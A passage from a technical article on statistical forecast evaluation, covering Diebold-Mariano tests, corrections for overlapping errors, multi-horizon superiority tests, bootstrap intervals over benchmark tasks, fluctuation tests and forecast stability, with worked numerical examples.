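The formula for ω² includes autocovariances up to lag h − 1 because forecast errors from neighboring origins contain many of the same shocks. On a random walk, the naive forecast's three-step error from origin t is ε(t+1) + ε(t+2) + ε(t+3). The error from origin t+1 is ε(t+2) + ε(t+3) + ε(t+4), which shares two of those shocks. The error from origin t+2 shares one, and the error from origin t+3 shares none. In general, the errors of the best possible forecast from origins j steps apart share h − j shocks, so they are correlated only up to lag h − 1.

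Real models are seldom the best possible, so their errors may be correlated at longer lags. Periods of high and low volatility also create correlation in d beyond lag h − 1. The tester can check for this correlation by calculating a few more autocovariances than the formula requires.

This overlap greatly reduces the information in a long-horizon test. For a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the squared errors from origins j steps apart have a correlation of (1 − j/h)². If two models' errors both follow this pattern and are independent of each other, the difference in their squared errors, d, has the same correlations. At h = 12, the variance of d̄ is then about eight times what it would be without overlap, because 1 + 2 × Σⱼ₌₁¹¹ (1 − j/12)² ≈ 8.03. A holdout with 120 monthly origins therefore gives about as much information on twelve-month forecasts as 15 independent forecasts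 would.

Moving the origin in small steps produces many windows but little extra evidence. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) compares forecasts with and without search data over 400-day stretches, each starting one day after the last. Neighboring stretches share 399 of their 400 days, so Velichko and Mahmoud treat the share of stretches in which search data helped as a measure of persistence, rather than counting the stretches as independent replications.

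### The small-sample correction

With few origins, the original test finds too many differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two changes. The tester multiplies the statistic by

√( (N + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/N) / N )

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. For example, suppose a tester scores two models two steps ahead from eight successive origins:

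| Origin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, squared error | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2, squared error | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss differential d | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The squared deviations of d from its mean add up to 30, so γ₀ is 30/8 = 3.75. The products of neighboring deviations add up to 12, so γ₁ is 12/8 = 1.5. This gives ω² = 3.75 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.75 and ω = 2.60, so DM is √8 × 2/2.60 = 2.18. The p-value is 0.03 under the normal distribution. The correction factor is √(5.25/8), or 0.81, which lowers the statistic to 1.76. The 5 percent critical value with seven degrees of freedom is 2.36, and the p-value is 0.12. Model 2's RMSE is 42 percent lower than model 1's, but the difference isn't significant with eight origins.

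The nine-value series has only three origins. At horizon 1, the naive forecast has an MSE of 2, and the forecast that adds 4 to the last value has an MSE of 12.67. The corrected statistic is 1.51 in favor of the naive forecast, below the 4.30 needed for significance with two degrees of freedom. The test cannot be computed at horizon 3, because ω and the correction factor are both zero when N equals h, whatever the errors are.

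The variance estimate can also be negative. With h = 2, this happens whenever the correlation between neighboring values of d is below −0.5. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative estimate about 20 percent of the time with 16 forecasts, over 40 percent with eight, and rarely with 64. They also list several published studies that applied the test at horizons of six or more with fewer than 25 forecasts.

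Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. This makes the statistic infinite, so the tester always finds a significant difference, even between equally accurate models. Treating the result as inconclusive avoids these false findings but misses real differences. For forecasts several steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which estimates the variance from the strength of the cycles in d and never gives a negative value.

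### Forecasts or models

Much of Diebold's 2012 paper criticizes how other economists use his test. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, which may come from surveys, markets, experts or a supplier's secret model. Many researchers instead fit two models on part of the data, then use the test to compare their errors on the rest and decide which model describes the economy better.

Diebold considers a holdout a poor way to choose a model, because it discards data that could have helped estimate the models. Classical tests of one regression against a larger one use the whole sample, as do information criteria, which raise a model's in-sample MSE to offset the advantage of extra parameters. For a linear regression with k coefficients and T observations, the Akaike criterion multiplies the MSE by e^(2k/T) and the Schwarz criterion by T^(k/T). With five coefficients and 100 observations,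 the increases are 11 and 26 percent. Diebold argues that these penalties protect against overfitting without a holdout, and that a holdout gives researchers a new way to cheat, by choosing where it begins.

Other work suggests that the two approaches are more closely related than they appear. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* compares a regression with a larger one that contains it, and relates the difference in their holdout MSE to Wald statistics, which are commonly used to test whether coefficients are zero.

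Diebold's argument is strong for small regressions, but it doesn't cover many forecasting methods. An information criterion needs a parameter count and a measure of fit on the training data, and neither is clearly defined for a pretrained model that learned from other series or for a planner who adjusts forecasts by hand. An information criterion also doesn't reflect the refitting schedule, whereas a backtest does. Diebold accepts the test for comparing forecasts, and he sees value in backtests for studying when a model does well. For example, he cites work arguing that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions.

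### Testing a method or testing a model

Researchers who use a holdout to compare models disagree about what "equally accurate" means. Suppose a series fluctuates independently with a variance of 100 around a true average of 2. One method always forecasts zero, so its expected MSE is 100 + 2² = 104. The other forecasts the average of the last n observations, so its expected MSE is 100 + 100/n, which is also 104 when n = 25.

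The two methods are equally accurate when the forecaster has 25 observations, but their underlying models are not, because a forecaster who knew the true average would have an MSE of 100. A test of the methods compares the accuracy of forecasts made with parameters estimated from a limited sample, while a test of the models compares the accuracy the forecasts would have with the true parameters.

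Kenneth West began the work on testing models at their true parameters, and Clark and McCracken extended it. Such a test has to correct for estimation error. If the true average in the example were zero, the models would be equally accurate at their true parameters, but the method that estimates the average would still have an expected MSE of 104, against 100 for the other method. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, show that the larger model's measured MSE is expected to be higher in such cases, and they adjust the test for this.

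In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) test forecasting methods instead, including their estimation error. In an early version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003) argue that West's framework doesn't necessarily help a forecaster choose the method that will do better in future. For most business uses, the relevant question is which method will do better, since nobody forecasts with the true parameters.

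The two approaches treat training windows differently. Giacomini and White's test allows a rolling training window, or parameters estimated once, but not an expanding window, because the expected loss differential can change as the window grows. In the example, as the window grows from 25 to 100 observations, the averaging method's expected MSE falls from 104 to 101 while the zero forecast's stays at 104. The expected loss differential moves from 0 to 3 during the test, so there is no single value to test.

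Tests of how models would forecast at their true parameter values can use expanding windows. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) shows how estimation error affects such tests with expanding windows, rolling windows and parameters estimated once. A test of whether certain linear models give biased forecasts needs no adjustment with an expanding window. If the parameters are estimated once, the variance must be multiplied by 1 + P/R, where P is the number of forecasts and R is the number of observations used for fitting. With 50 forecasts and 100 observations, the factor is 1.5. Estimation error matters little if P is small relative to R, but even a ratio of 0.25 was not always small enough in the paper's simulations.

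Clark and McCracken (2009) test whether two models forecast equally well with an expanding window when one model contains the other. They assume the larger model's extra coefficients are small but not zero, so that the two models are equally accurate at the available sample size, as in the example with n = 25. They then find the critical values with a bootstrap, which simulates many new samples from the data. In a forum post about *DMARIANO*, a program that runs the Diebold-Mariano test, Clark calls this bootstrap the most accurate option but says the ordinary test is conservative at short horizons. If the ordinary test favors the larger model, the finding is probably real.

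An expanding window may have little effect on the ordinary test because, as Diebold notes, the drift in the loss differential can be small enough to ignore. If the window in the example grew from 400 to 500 observations, the expected MSE of the averaging method would fall only from 100.25 to 100.20. The drift is a serious problem when the holdout point is early and the models need a lot of data.

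The strict null hypothesis in Giacomini and White's framework is that the two methods have equal expected loss at every origin, given what the forecaster knew then. With squared error, two different forecasts can only satisfy this if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that this can't hold with a rolling training window, and that it fails for many common types of series even when there are no parameters to estimate. Equal loss on average over time is a weaker and more plausible condition.

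### Testing each horizon separately

A multi-horizon backtest gives one Diebold-Mariano statistic per horizon, and testers often report them all. If a tester compares two equally accurate models at 23 horizons and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5 percent level is 69 percent. Results at neighboring horizons are strongly correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

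Separate tests at each horizon can also be hard to interpret together. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, compared recursive and direct forecasts of American production workers' earnings from 2 to 24 months ahead. Direct forecasts did better at most horizons, but the difference was significant at only six of the 23, and recursive forecasts did better at another six. A researcher who reported only a few horizons could have reached different conclusions depending on which ones they chose.

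Quaedvlieg proposes two ways of judging all horizons at once. Write μₕ for the expected loss differential at horizon h, so that a positive value favors model 2:

- Uniform superiority means that model 2 is better at every horizon, so the smallest μₕ is above zero. The test statistic is the smallest of the Diebold-Mariano statistics.
- Average superiority means that model 2 is better on a weighted average, so w₁μ₁ + … + w_Hμ_H is above zero, with weights that add up to 1. The tester averages the loss differentials over horizons at each origin and runs a Diebold-Mariano test on the resulting series.

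Uniform superiority implies average superiority, but not the reverse. Average superiority also depends on the weights given to the horizons. In the nine-value example, the naive forecast has MSEs of 2.00, 3.67 and 20.67 at the three horizons, and the forecast that adds 4 has 12.67, 6.33 and 4.67, so neither is uniformly better. With equal weights, the forecast that adds 4 has the lower average, 7.89 against 8.78. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the naive forecast has the lower average, 5.67 against 9.22. The tester should therefore set the weights before seeing the results.

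Errors at different horizons are correlated, so testing two horizons together adds much less information than doubling the length of the holdout. Including long horizons can even make a difference in accuracy harder to detect, because the loss differential usually becomes noisier as the horizon grows.

### Recursive and direct forecasts of 170 series

Quaedvlieg applied his tests to 170 monthly American economic series from 1959 to 2002, which earlier researchers had used to compare recursive and direct forecasts. He fitted autoregressions on a rolling window of 120 months and forecast 2 to 24 months ahead, leaving out the one-month horizon because the two strategies give identical forecasts there. He either fixed the number of past values at 4 or 12, or selected it with one of two information criteria.

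| Test | Share of series with significantly better recursive forecasts |
|---|---|
| One horizon, 24 months | about 30%, or about 60% with 12 past values |
| Uniform superiority, 2 to 24 months | about 20% |
| Average superiority, 2 to 24 months | 50–70% |

Results at single horizons were erratic. When the models used four past values, recursive forecasts were significantly better for almost half of the series at 19 months but for about 30 percent at 20 months. Direct forecasts were significantly better about as often as expected by chance, except at some short horizons when the number of past values was chosen with the criterion that favors small models.

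Quaedvlieg judged the smallest statistic with a moving block bootstrap, which builds new samples from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive origins and recalculates the smallest statistic for each sample. Using blocks preserves much of the correlation between neighboring origins. The smallest of many statistics tends to be low even when the models are equally good, so his critical value falls as the number of horizons grows and can drop below zero. For one series, a ratio for manufacturing and trade, he found recursive forecasts uniformly better even though they did worse at 24 months.

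### What remained of the uniform test

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that the critical value from Quaedvlieg's bootstrap is too low. The bootstrap assumes that the models are equally accurate at every horizon. But a model also fails to be uniformly superior if it is better at all horizons except one, where the two are equal. The smallest statistic then almost always comes from that horizon, because the others are large. It behaves like a single Diebold-Mariano statistic, which often exceeds a critical value designed for the smallest of many such statistics.

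The bootstrap sets the critical value so that all H statistics exceed it together 5 percent of the time. If the horizons are independent, each statistic exceeds it with probability 0.05^(1/H). When the models are equal at only one horizon, this is also the rate of false findings, which is 22 percent for two horizons, 55 percent for five and 74 percent for ten. Correlation between horizons lowers these figures, but Monschang and colleagues still found severe distortions in simulations with correlated horizons, and the distortions grew with the number of horizons.

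The corrected test keeps the same statistic but compares it with the ordinary one-sided critical value, 1.645 at the 5 percent level. It therefore supports a claim of uniform superiority only if the model is significantly better at each horizon separately. The test needs no bootstrap, and in large samples its false-positive rate does not exceed the chosen level. However, it is conservative, and more so when the models are equally accurate at several horizons.

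Monschang and colleagues repeated the analysis for the four series that Quaedvlieg had discussed in detail. For the manufacturing and trade ratio and an interest rate, Quaedvlieg had found recursive forecasts uniformly better for every choice of longest horizon. With the corrected critical value, this result was significant only when the longest horizon was two months. The comparison starts at two months, so that test covers a single horizon, and there is no evidence of uniform superiority over any longer range. For employment, the smallest statistic was negative because direct forecasts did slightly better two months ahead. For a bond yield, where Quaedvlieg had favored direct forecasts, no result remained significant. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026) is the peer-reviewed version of this work.

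The estimate of 20 percent for all 170 series used the same faulty critical values, so it is probably much too high. The average test is an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test on one series, so the criticism doesn't affect it. The evidence that recursive forecasts are usually better on average still stands for these data and equal weights.

### Bootstrapping over tasks

On a benchmark with many tasks, the ranking may also depend on which tasks were selected. Shchur and colleagues test this for fev-bench with a paired bootstrap. They store every model's error on each of the 100 tasks, draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, and recalculate the win rate and skill score of one model against another. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval.

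The paired bootstrap uses the same tasks for both models in each draw, so a task that is hard for both has little effect on the comparison. Shchur and colleagues therefore report intervals for pairs of models and not for each model's overall score. If one model beats another on 60 of 100 tasks, the interval for its win rate runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so its lead is barely distinguishable from a tie.

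This method assumes that tasks are independent, which is wrong if several tasks use the same data. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a plain transformer with a standard training recipe can match the leading pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark whose 97 tasks come from only 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. Of these combinations, 34 have one horizon and 21 have three. Wen and colleagues therefore draw whole combinations, with all their horizons, and draw the one-horizon and three-horizon groups separately so that every sample has the same proportion of each as the benchmark.

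If a model's advantage were identical at all three horizons of a dataset, drawing the 97 tasks separately would make the interval about a third too narrow. These are some of their results, as ratios of average MASE, where a value below 1 favors the model named first:

| Benchmark | Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Plain transformer / Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.987–1.041 |
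| GIFT-Eval | Plain transformer / Timer-S1 | 1.020 | 0.982–1.062 |
| TIME | Plain transformer / Timer-S1 | 0.956 | 0.916–0.990 |
| TIME | Plain transformer with more training data / without | 0.986 | 0.975–0.995 |

The 1.4 percent gap between the two versions of the plain transformer is statistically significant, but the larger 2.0 percent gap between the transformer and Timer-S1, another pretrained model, is not. The two versions share a design and most of their training data, so their relative performance varies less from task to task. The transformer was also slightly behind Timer-S1 on one benchmark and clearly ahead on the other.

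A bootstrap that resamples a company's products has the same problem: errors from the same month are related, so its intervals are too narrow. The tester can instead average the loss differential over all products at each origin and run the Diebold-Mariano test on that single series, or resample blocks of origins, keeping all the products at each origin together. With either method, the estimated uncertainty reflects how few separate periods the data cover.

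### What the intervals leave out

A bootstrap over tasks captures only the variation between tasks. Training a neural network again with a different random start gives a different model, but Wen and colleagues trained each full-scale version only once. For a separate experiment, they trained the plain transformer again with the same data recipe and settings on different hardware. Its average MASE on GIFT-Eval was 0.719, compared with 0.712 for the original. Variation between training runs might therefore matter, because this 1 percent difference is nearly as large as the original's 1.3 percent gap to Chronos-2. Measuring that variation requires training each model several times, which is expensive for large models.

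The intervals also don't account for the number of comparisons. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so if all of them were equally good, four or five pairs would still appear to differ at the 5 percent level. One solution is a model confidence set, which starts with all the models and removes the worst one at a time until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. Quaedvlieg extended this procedure to several horizons, but the version built on uniform superiority uses the same faulty critical values.

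Every interval also assumes that future tasks will resemble those in the benchmark. Resampling existing tasks and past origins can't produce a kind of series missing from the benchmark or a market change that hasn't happened yet.

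## What an average RMSE says about consistency over time

The pooled RMSE of a backtest depends on the size of the errors but not on their order, so shuffling the evaluation windows doesn't change it. It therefore can't show whether a model got worse over time, improved, or had one bad spell.

Suppose three models forecast the same four windows of equal length, with these window RMSEs:

| Model | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Pooled RMSE |
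|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.61 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2.65 | 2 |

Model B is more accurate than A in three windows out of four, but its worst window is worse than A's. Model C gets steadily worse. Its window MSEs are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so if the trend continues, the next window will have an MSE of 9 and an RMSE of 3. Reversing the order of C's windows would turn the decline into an improvement without changing the pooled RMSE of 2.

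### Reading unevenness from two averages

Readers can calculate how much the RMSE varies between windows if a report gives both the pooled RMSE and the mean window RMSE. For windows of equal size, the variance of the window RMSEs is the pooled MSE minus the square of the mean window RMSE. Model B has a pooled MSE of 4 and a mean window RMSE of 1.65, so the standard deviation is √(4 − 2.73), or 1.13, about two thirds of the mean. The standard deviation is 0.61 for model C and zero for model A.

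The same calculation works on published results. In the Beijing air-quality forecasts by Gondal and colleagues, SARIMAX's pooled RMSE of 46.88 and mean weekly RMSE of 41.66 imply that its weekly RMSEs had a standard deviation of about 21.5, or half their mean. For Prophet, the standard deviation was about 14, or 29 percent of the mean. (These values are approximate, because some weeks had missing hours.)

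Rounding limits the method. If a report gives both averages as 2.0, the true values could be 2.05 and 1.95, and the standard deviation could be as high as 0.63. If it gives both as 2.00, the standard deviation could be at most 0.20.

Windows can also be very uneven without anything being wrong with the model. If the 12 errors in a window are independent and normally distributed, the window MSE has a standard deviation of 41 percent of its mean. Errors along one forecast path are usually correlated, which makes the windows differ more. For the naive forecast of a random walk with H = 12, the standard deviation is 116 percent of the mean, although the process never changes and no better forecast exists.

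### When the average is the right summary

The pooled RMSE is the right summary if the loss from an error rises with its square and the conditions that produced the errors will last. Models A and B then have the same total loss. The order of their windows is due to chance, so a forecaster should ignore it and use the average loss as the best estimate of future loss. Clark and McCracken describe forecast tests as a way to use the average loss on the holdout to learn about a model's unknown future accuracy. The standard theory they review assumes that the losses are stationary.

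Averaging over all the errors gives a more precise RMSE than splitting them into windows. With 48 independent errors, the RMSE is typically off by about 10 percent. Splitting them into four windows of 12 gives four RMSEs that are each typically off by about 20 percent.

With other costs, A and B are no longer equally good. If a company pays a penalty whenever the typical error in a quarter exceeds 3, it should prefer A. If its costs rise in proportion to the window RMSE, it should prefer B, whose mean window RMSE is lower.

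### What makes the average misleading

Changing volatility is the most common problem. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first half of the holdout and 3 in the second half. The pooled RMSE is √5, or about 2.24, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second. If the higher volatility lasts, the forecaster should expect an RMSE of 3.

Accuracy can change even when the relationship between the variables doesn't. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives several theoretical examples. In one, the series follows

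y(t) = β·x(t−1) + ε(t)

where x and ε are independent and average zero. A forecaster who ignores x and always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of β² times the variance of x, plus the variance of ε. With β = 1 and a variance of 1 for ε, a rise in the variance of x from 1 to 4 raises the expected MSE from 2 to 5, although β is constant. Changes can also cancel. If β rises from 0 to 1 while the variance of ε falls from 2 to 1, and the variance of x stays at 1, the expected MSE remains 2 even though the series has become predictable. Rossi concludes that forecasters should check whether accuracy has changed, not whether a model's parameters have.

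Uneven coverage of the seasons also distorts the average. Suppose a toy seller's one-month-ahead forecasts have an RMSE of 10 from January to October and 40 in November and December. The pooled RMSE is 18.7 over a full year, 17.7 over a 14-month holdout that begins in January, and 23.0 over one that begins in November, because that holdout contains two Christmas seasons. Scoring a whole number of years avoids the problem.

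A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in how a series behaves. Rossi cites Clements and Hendry, who argue that shifts in a series' average level do the most damage to forecasts. If the break falls inside the holdout, the average error can make two very different models look alike. Suppose model 1 has an MSE of 1 before the break and 5 after it, while model 2 has 5 before and 1 after. If the break splits the holdout in half, both have a pooled MSE of 3, but model 2 is the better choice today.

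Signed errors can cancel in the same way. Rossi examined two-quarter-ahead forecasts of American inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. The usual test, from Mincer and Zarnowitz, checks whether the forecast errors average zero and are unrelated to the forecasts. Neither set failed it (p = 0.81 and 0.80), because the early and late errors offset each other. Repeating the test over a moving window, with a stricter threshold, showed significant bias in both.

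A break after the holdout is worse because no backtest can detect it. A backtest on 2003 to 2007 would have shown that forecasts of American GDP growth three quarters ahead were roughly on target, but both the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters then badly underestimated the recession.

### Checking accuracy window by window

Plotting each window's RMSE against its forecast origin takes a few minutes and shows most of what the average leaves out. Model C's decline and model B's bad last window are obvious on the plot.

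Overlapping windows can make a plot of window RMSE by forecast origin misleading. With a step of 1, one unusual value affects up to H consecutive windows, so a single bad day in a test with a 28-day horizon can look like a bad month. The rise in RMSE also appears before the event that caused it. In a monthly test with H = 12, a collapse in April 2020 first raises the window RMSE at the April 2019 origin. Plotting the squared errors at one horizon against the outcome date avoids both problems.

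A high window RMSE may mean that the period was hard to forecast or that the model failed. Dividing it by the RMSE of a baseline in the same window helps to separate these explanations. Here is model B against two possible baselines:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.61 |
| Baseline that also struggles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
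| Baseline that doesn't | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.4 |

If the baseline's error rose as well, window 4 was hard to forecast and B kept its lead. If the baseline's error stayed at 1.5, something about B stopped working. A poor baseline forecast can also distort the ratio. After a strike in March 2024, for example, the seasonal naive forecast for March 2025 repeats the strike month and is far off, so any sensible model gets an excellent ratio without having improved.

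Testers with many series can't look at every plot, so they need summary numbers, such as the spread of the window RMSEs, the worst window's RMSE, and the share of windows in which one model beats another. Like the average, these numbers stay the same if the windows are shuffled, so they measure unevenness but not drift. To tell a single failure from a decline in models B and C, testers would need a plot, or at least a comparison of the first and last windows.

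These summaries are also unreliable when there are few windows. If A and B were equally likely to win each of four independent windows, one of them would win at least three 62.5 percent of the time. B's three wins out of four are therefore almost no evidence that it is better. With 20 independent windows, a model needs at least 15 wins for the result to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

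The RMSE of the worst window tends to rise as the tester adds windows. If a model has a true RMSE of 2 and each window holds 12 independent errors, the worst of four windows will have an RMSE of about 2.4 on average, and the worst of 40 about 2.9. Models should therefore be compared on the same windows.

Forecasts with similar RMSEs can also differ in their errors, such as in the errors' signs and how widely they scatter at each horizon. Velichko and Mahmoud tested whether Google searches for "covid test" help forecast the share of tests that come back positive. Adding the searches did not lower the RMSE on average, but in 72 percent of windows it produced a positive response on their measure of how the distribution of errors changes with the horizon. It is unclear whether a user would benefit from this change, and the 72 percent comes from heavily overlapping windows.

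### The fluctuation test

Plots are easy to over-interpret, because some stretch of any holdout will favor one model by luck. The Diebold-Mariano test can't identify such stretches because it only compares average accuracy. When the models' relative accuracy really does change over time, the test also overestimates the noise in the loss differential. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that, in large samples, the test then almost never finds a difference between models that are equally accurate on average, instead of doing so 5 percent of the time. With enough data, it can still detect a real difference in the average.

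Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed a test of the whole time path of relative accuracy. The tester picks a length m, takes the m consecutive loss differentials around each date t, and computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic on them:

F(t) = √m · (mean of d over the m origins around t) / ω

where ω estimates the noise in d, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. The tester plots F(t) for every date and compares the largest absolute value with a critical value. If it is higher, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two models were equally accurate throughout.

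The critical value has to be above the usual 1.96 because the test takes the largest of many statistics. Suppose m is a fifth of the holdout, so five separate windows fit. If the models are equally accurate, at least one of five independent statistics will fall outside ±1.96 about 23 percent of the time. A threshold of 2.57 brings that back to 5 percent. Moving the window one origin at a time creates more chances for a large statistic to arise by luck, so the proper threshold is higher still. Giacomini and Rossi published critical values for this purpose. If m covers the whole holdout, there is only one statistic, and the test becomes an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test.

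A short window (small m) can reveal a brief advantage but gives noisy statistics, while a long one averages brief advantages away. A tester who tries several window lengths and reports the most striking result has the same problem as one who tries several holdout points.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to monetary models of exchange rates, with the random walk as the benchmark. Rossi's 2021 review gives a simpler case, with monthly data on the pound and the dollar since 1973. One forecast is that the rate won't change. The other comes from uncovered interest parity, the theory that the gap between two countries' interest rates predicts the movement of their exchange rate. Rossi reports average errors of 0.0245 for the no-change forecast and 0.0249 for interest parity. (Rossi calls these mean squared errors, but they must be RMSEs, since an MSE of 0.0245 would mean that the pound typically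 moved by 16 percent a month.)

Ordinary tests find no significant difference between the two. The fluctuation test finds that interest parity was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. The later years cancel out that early advantage, so it doesn't show up in the average.

It is less clear how a forecaster should use such a finding. Interest parity's advantage in the mid-1980s is visible in hindsight, but someone who switched to it in 1990 for that reason would have gained nothing. Rossi describes similar "pockets" of predictability for the American equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. In yearly data, the default spread on corporate bonds beat a random-walk forecast mainly in the 1950s, and none of the predictors beat the historical average.

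A method's advantage may be short-lived because investors copy it until it stops working. In *Exchange Rate Predictability*, Rossi (2013) cites a study in which some trading rules lost their advantage soon after publication. The advantage may also have been a fluke that researchers found by trying many predictors. Rossi found that whether a forecast beats the random walk depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period and the method of evaluation.

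The fluctuation test suits gradual changes, so Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a one-time reversal test for a single large switch in relative accuracy. It tries each date in the middle 70 percent of the holdout as the possible date of the switch and takes the strongest result. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest using standard tests for a change in the mean of the loss differential instead.

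In *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, Perron and Yamamoto (2018) test whether a single model's losses changed. They recommend fitting the model once and not refitting it during the test, because refitting lets in data from after a break and makes the break harder to see. Fitting once helps to detect a break, but not to measure accuracy under a regular refitting schedule.

A forecaster without time for these tests can compare the pooled RMSE with the RMSE of the most recent windows. For model C, these are 2 and 2.65. The recent figure is the better guide if conditions have changed permanently, but it is less precise because it is based on fewer errors. Choosing a training window involves the same trade-off, which has no general solution.

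### Stable accuracy and stable forecasts

A model is consistent if its accuracy holds from one window to the next. Forecast stability instead describes how little the forecast for a fixed date changes as the origin moves closer to that date. Rossi gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts a country's average growth rate. This forecast is perfectly stable because it never changes, but it is accurate in normal years and poor in booms and recessions.

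In the nine-value example, the naive forecasts for time 7 are 20 from origin 4, 21 from origin 5 and 23 from origin 6. Their variance, with a divisor of n − 1, is 2.33. Adding 4 to every forecast gives 24, 25 and 27, which are just as stable because their variance is the same. They are much less accurate, though, because the actual value is 22 and the errors change from 2, 1 and −1 to −2, −3 and −5.

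Stability matters because people act on early forecasts. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a planner whose forecast of June demand changes from 10,000 units in January to 14,000 in February and 9,500 in March. If the planner orders stock in February, the supplier may not let them cancel in March. Frequent changes also reduce trust. The economist William Nordhaus reported in 1987 that one forecaster smoothed his forecasts because a more accurate but jumpy forecast "would drive his customers ...".

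*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the cost of forecast instability. A seller of perishable goods orders stock three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, at rising cost. Two forecasters are equally accurate at each stage, and both start with a large bias that halves at each update. The stable forecaster's bias keeps the same sign, while the unstable forecaster's bias changes sign at each update, so its forecasts move three times as far.

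| Selling price | Ordering strategy | Profit, unstable | Profit, stable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best order at each stage | 162.46 | 163.81 | +0.8% |
| 10 | Cautious early orders | 162.40 | 164.41 | +1.2% |
| 5 | Best order at each stage | 63.61 | 64.96 | +2.1% |
| 5 | Cautious early orders | 63.21 | 65.39 | +3.5% |

If the seller waits until the last moment to order, the two forecasters earn the same profit, because only the final forecast matters. The size of the gain depends on the assumed costs, so the percentages don't apply to a real shop. The example still proves that two sets of forecasts with equal errors at every horizon can differ in value.

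### A score that includes stability

Ma and colleagues combine accuracy and stability in one number, which they call the forecast accuracy and coherence score, or AC score:

AC = accuracy term + λ × stability term

A lower score is better, and λ sets how much weight stability gets. The score also works for probabilistic forecasts, where it compares whole distributions, but it is easiest to follow for point forecasts. The accuracy term takes the square root of a weighted sum of the H squared errors at each origin, with one weight per horizon, then averages the results over origins. With equal weights that add up to 1, this is the mean window RMSE. The stability term does the same with the differences between consecutive origins' forecasts for the same dates.

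For the naive forecast in the nine-value example, the accuracy term is 2.81. The forecasts for times 6 and 7 change by 1 between origins 4 and 5, and those for times 7 and 8 change by 2 between origins 5 and 6. With weights of 1/3, these changes give √(2/3) and √(8/3), which average 1.22. With λ = 0.5, the AC score is 2.81 + 0.61 = 3.43.

The score is differentiable, so it can also serve as a training objective. Ma and colleagues tested this on the 414 hourly series from the M4 competition, forecasting up to 24 hours ahead with a seasonal autoregressive model. They fitted the model to each series twice, first by the standard method, which aims at one-step accuracy, and then by minimizing the AC score with λ = 0.5 and more weight on the short horizons. They used the first 60 percent of each series for fitting and the rest for testing.

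For the median series, training on the AC score reduced the variance of the forecasts for the same hour by 15.8 percent. It raised the one-step-ahead MSE by 3.9 percent, or about 2 percent in RMSE. From three hours ahead, the new forecasts were more accurate, and their MSE fell the most, by about 6 percent, at 9 to 12 hours. For a quarter of the series, the one-step MSE rose by 9 percent or more.

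The gain at longer horizons probably comes from training on all 24 horizons rather than from stability. Ma and colleagues made both changes at once, with a new objective that covers every horizon and penalizes revisions. Training a model on the horizons that matter often improves it at those horizons. When they repeated the experiment with equal weights on all horizons, the forecasts were more accurate overall, which fits this explanation. A run with λ = 0 would separate the two effects.

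### Whether stability costs accuracy

Smoothing the best possible forecast always makes it less accurate, because each revision reflects new information. On a random walk, the naive forecast for a fixed date changes by exactly the latest shock, with variance σ². Averaging the newest forecast with the previous one halves the variance of the revisions but adds 0.25σ² to the MSE at every horizon. This raises the MSE by 25 percent one step ahead but by only about 2 percent twelve steps ahead.

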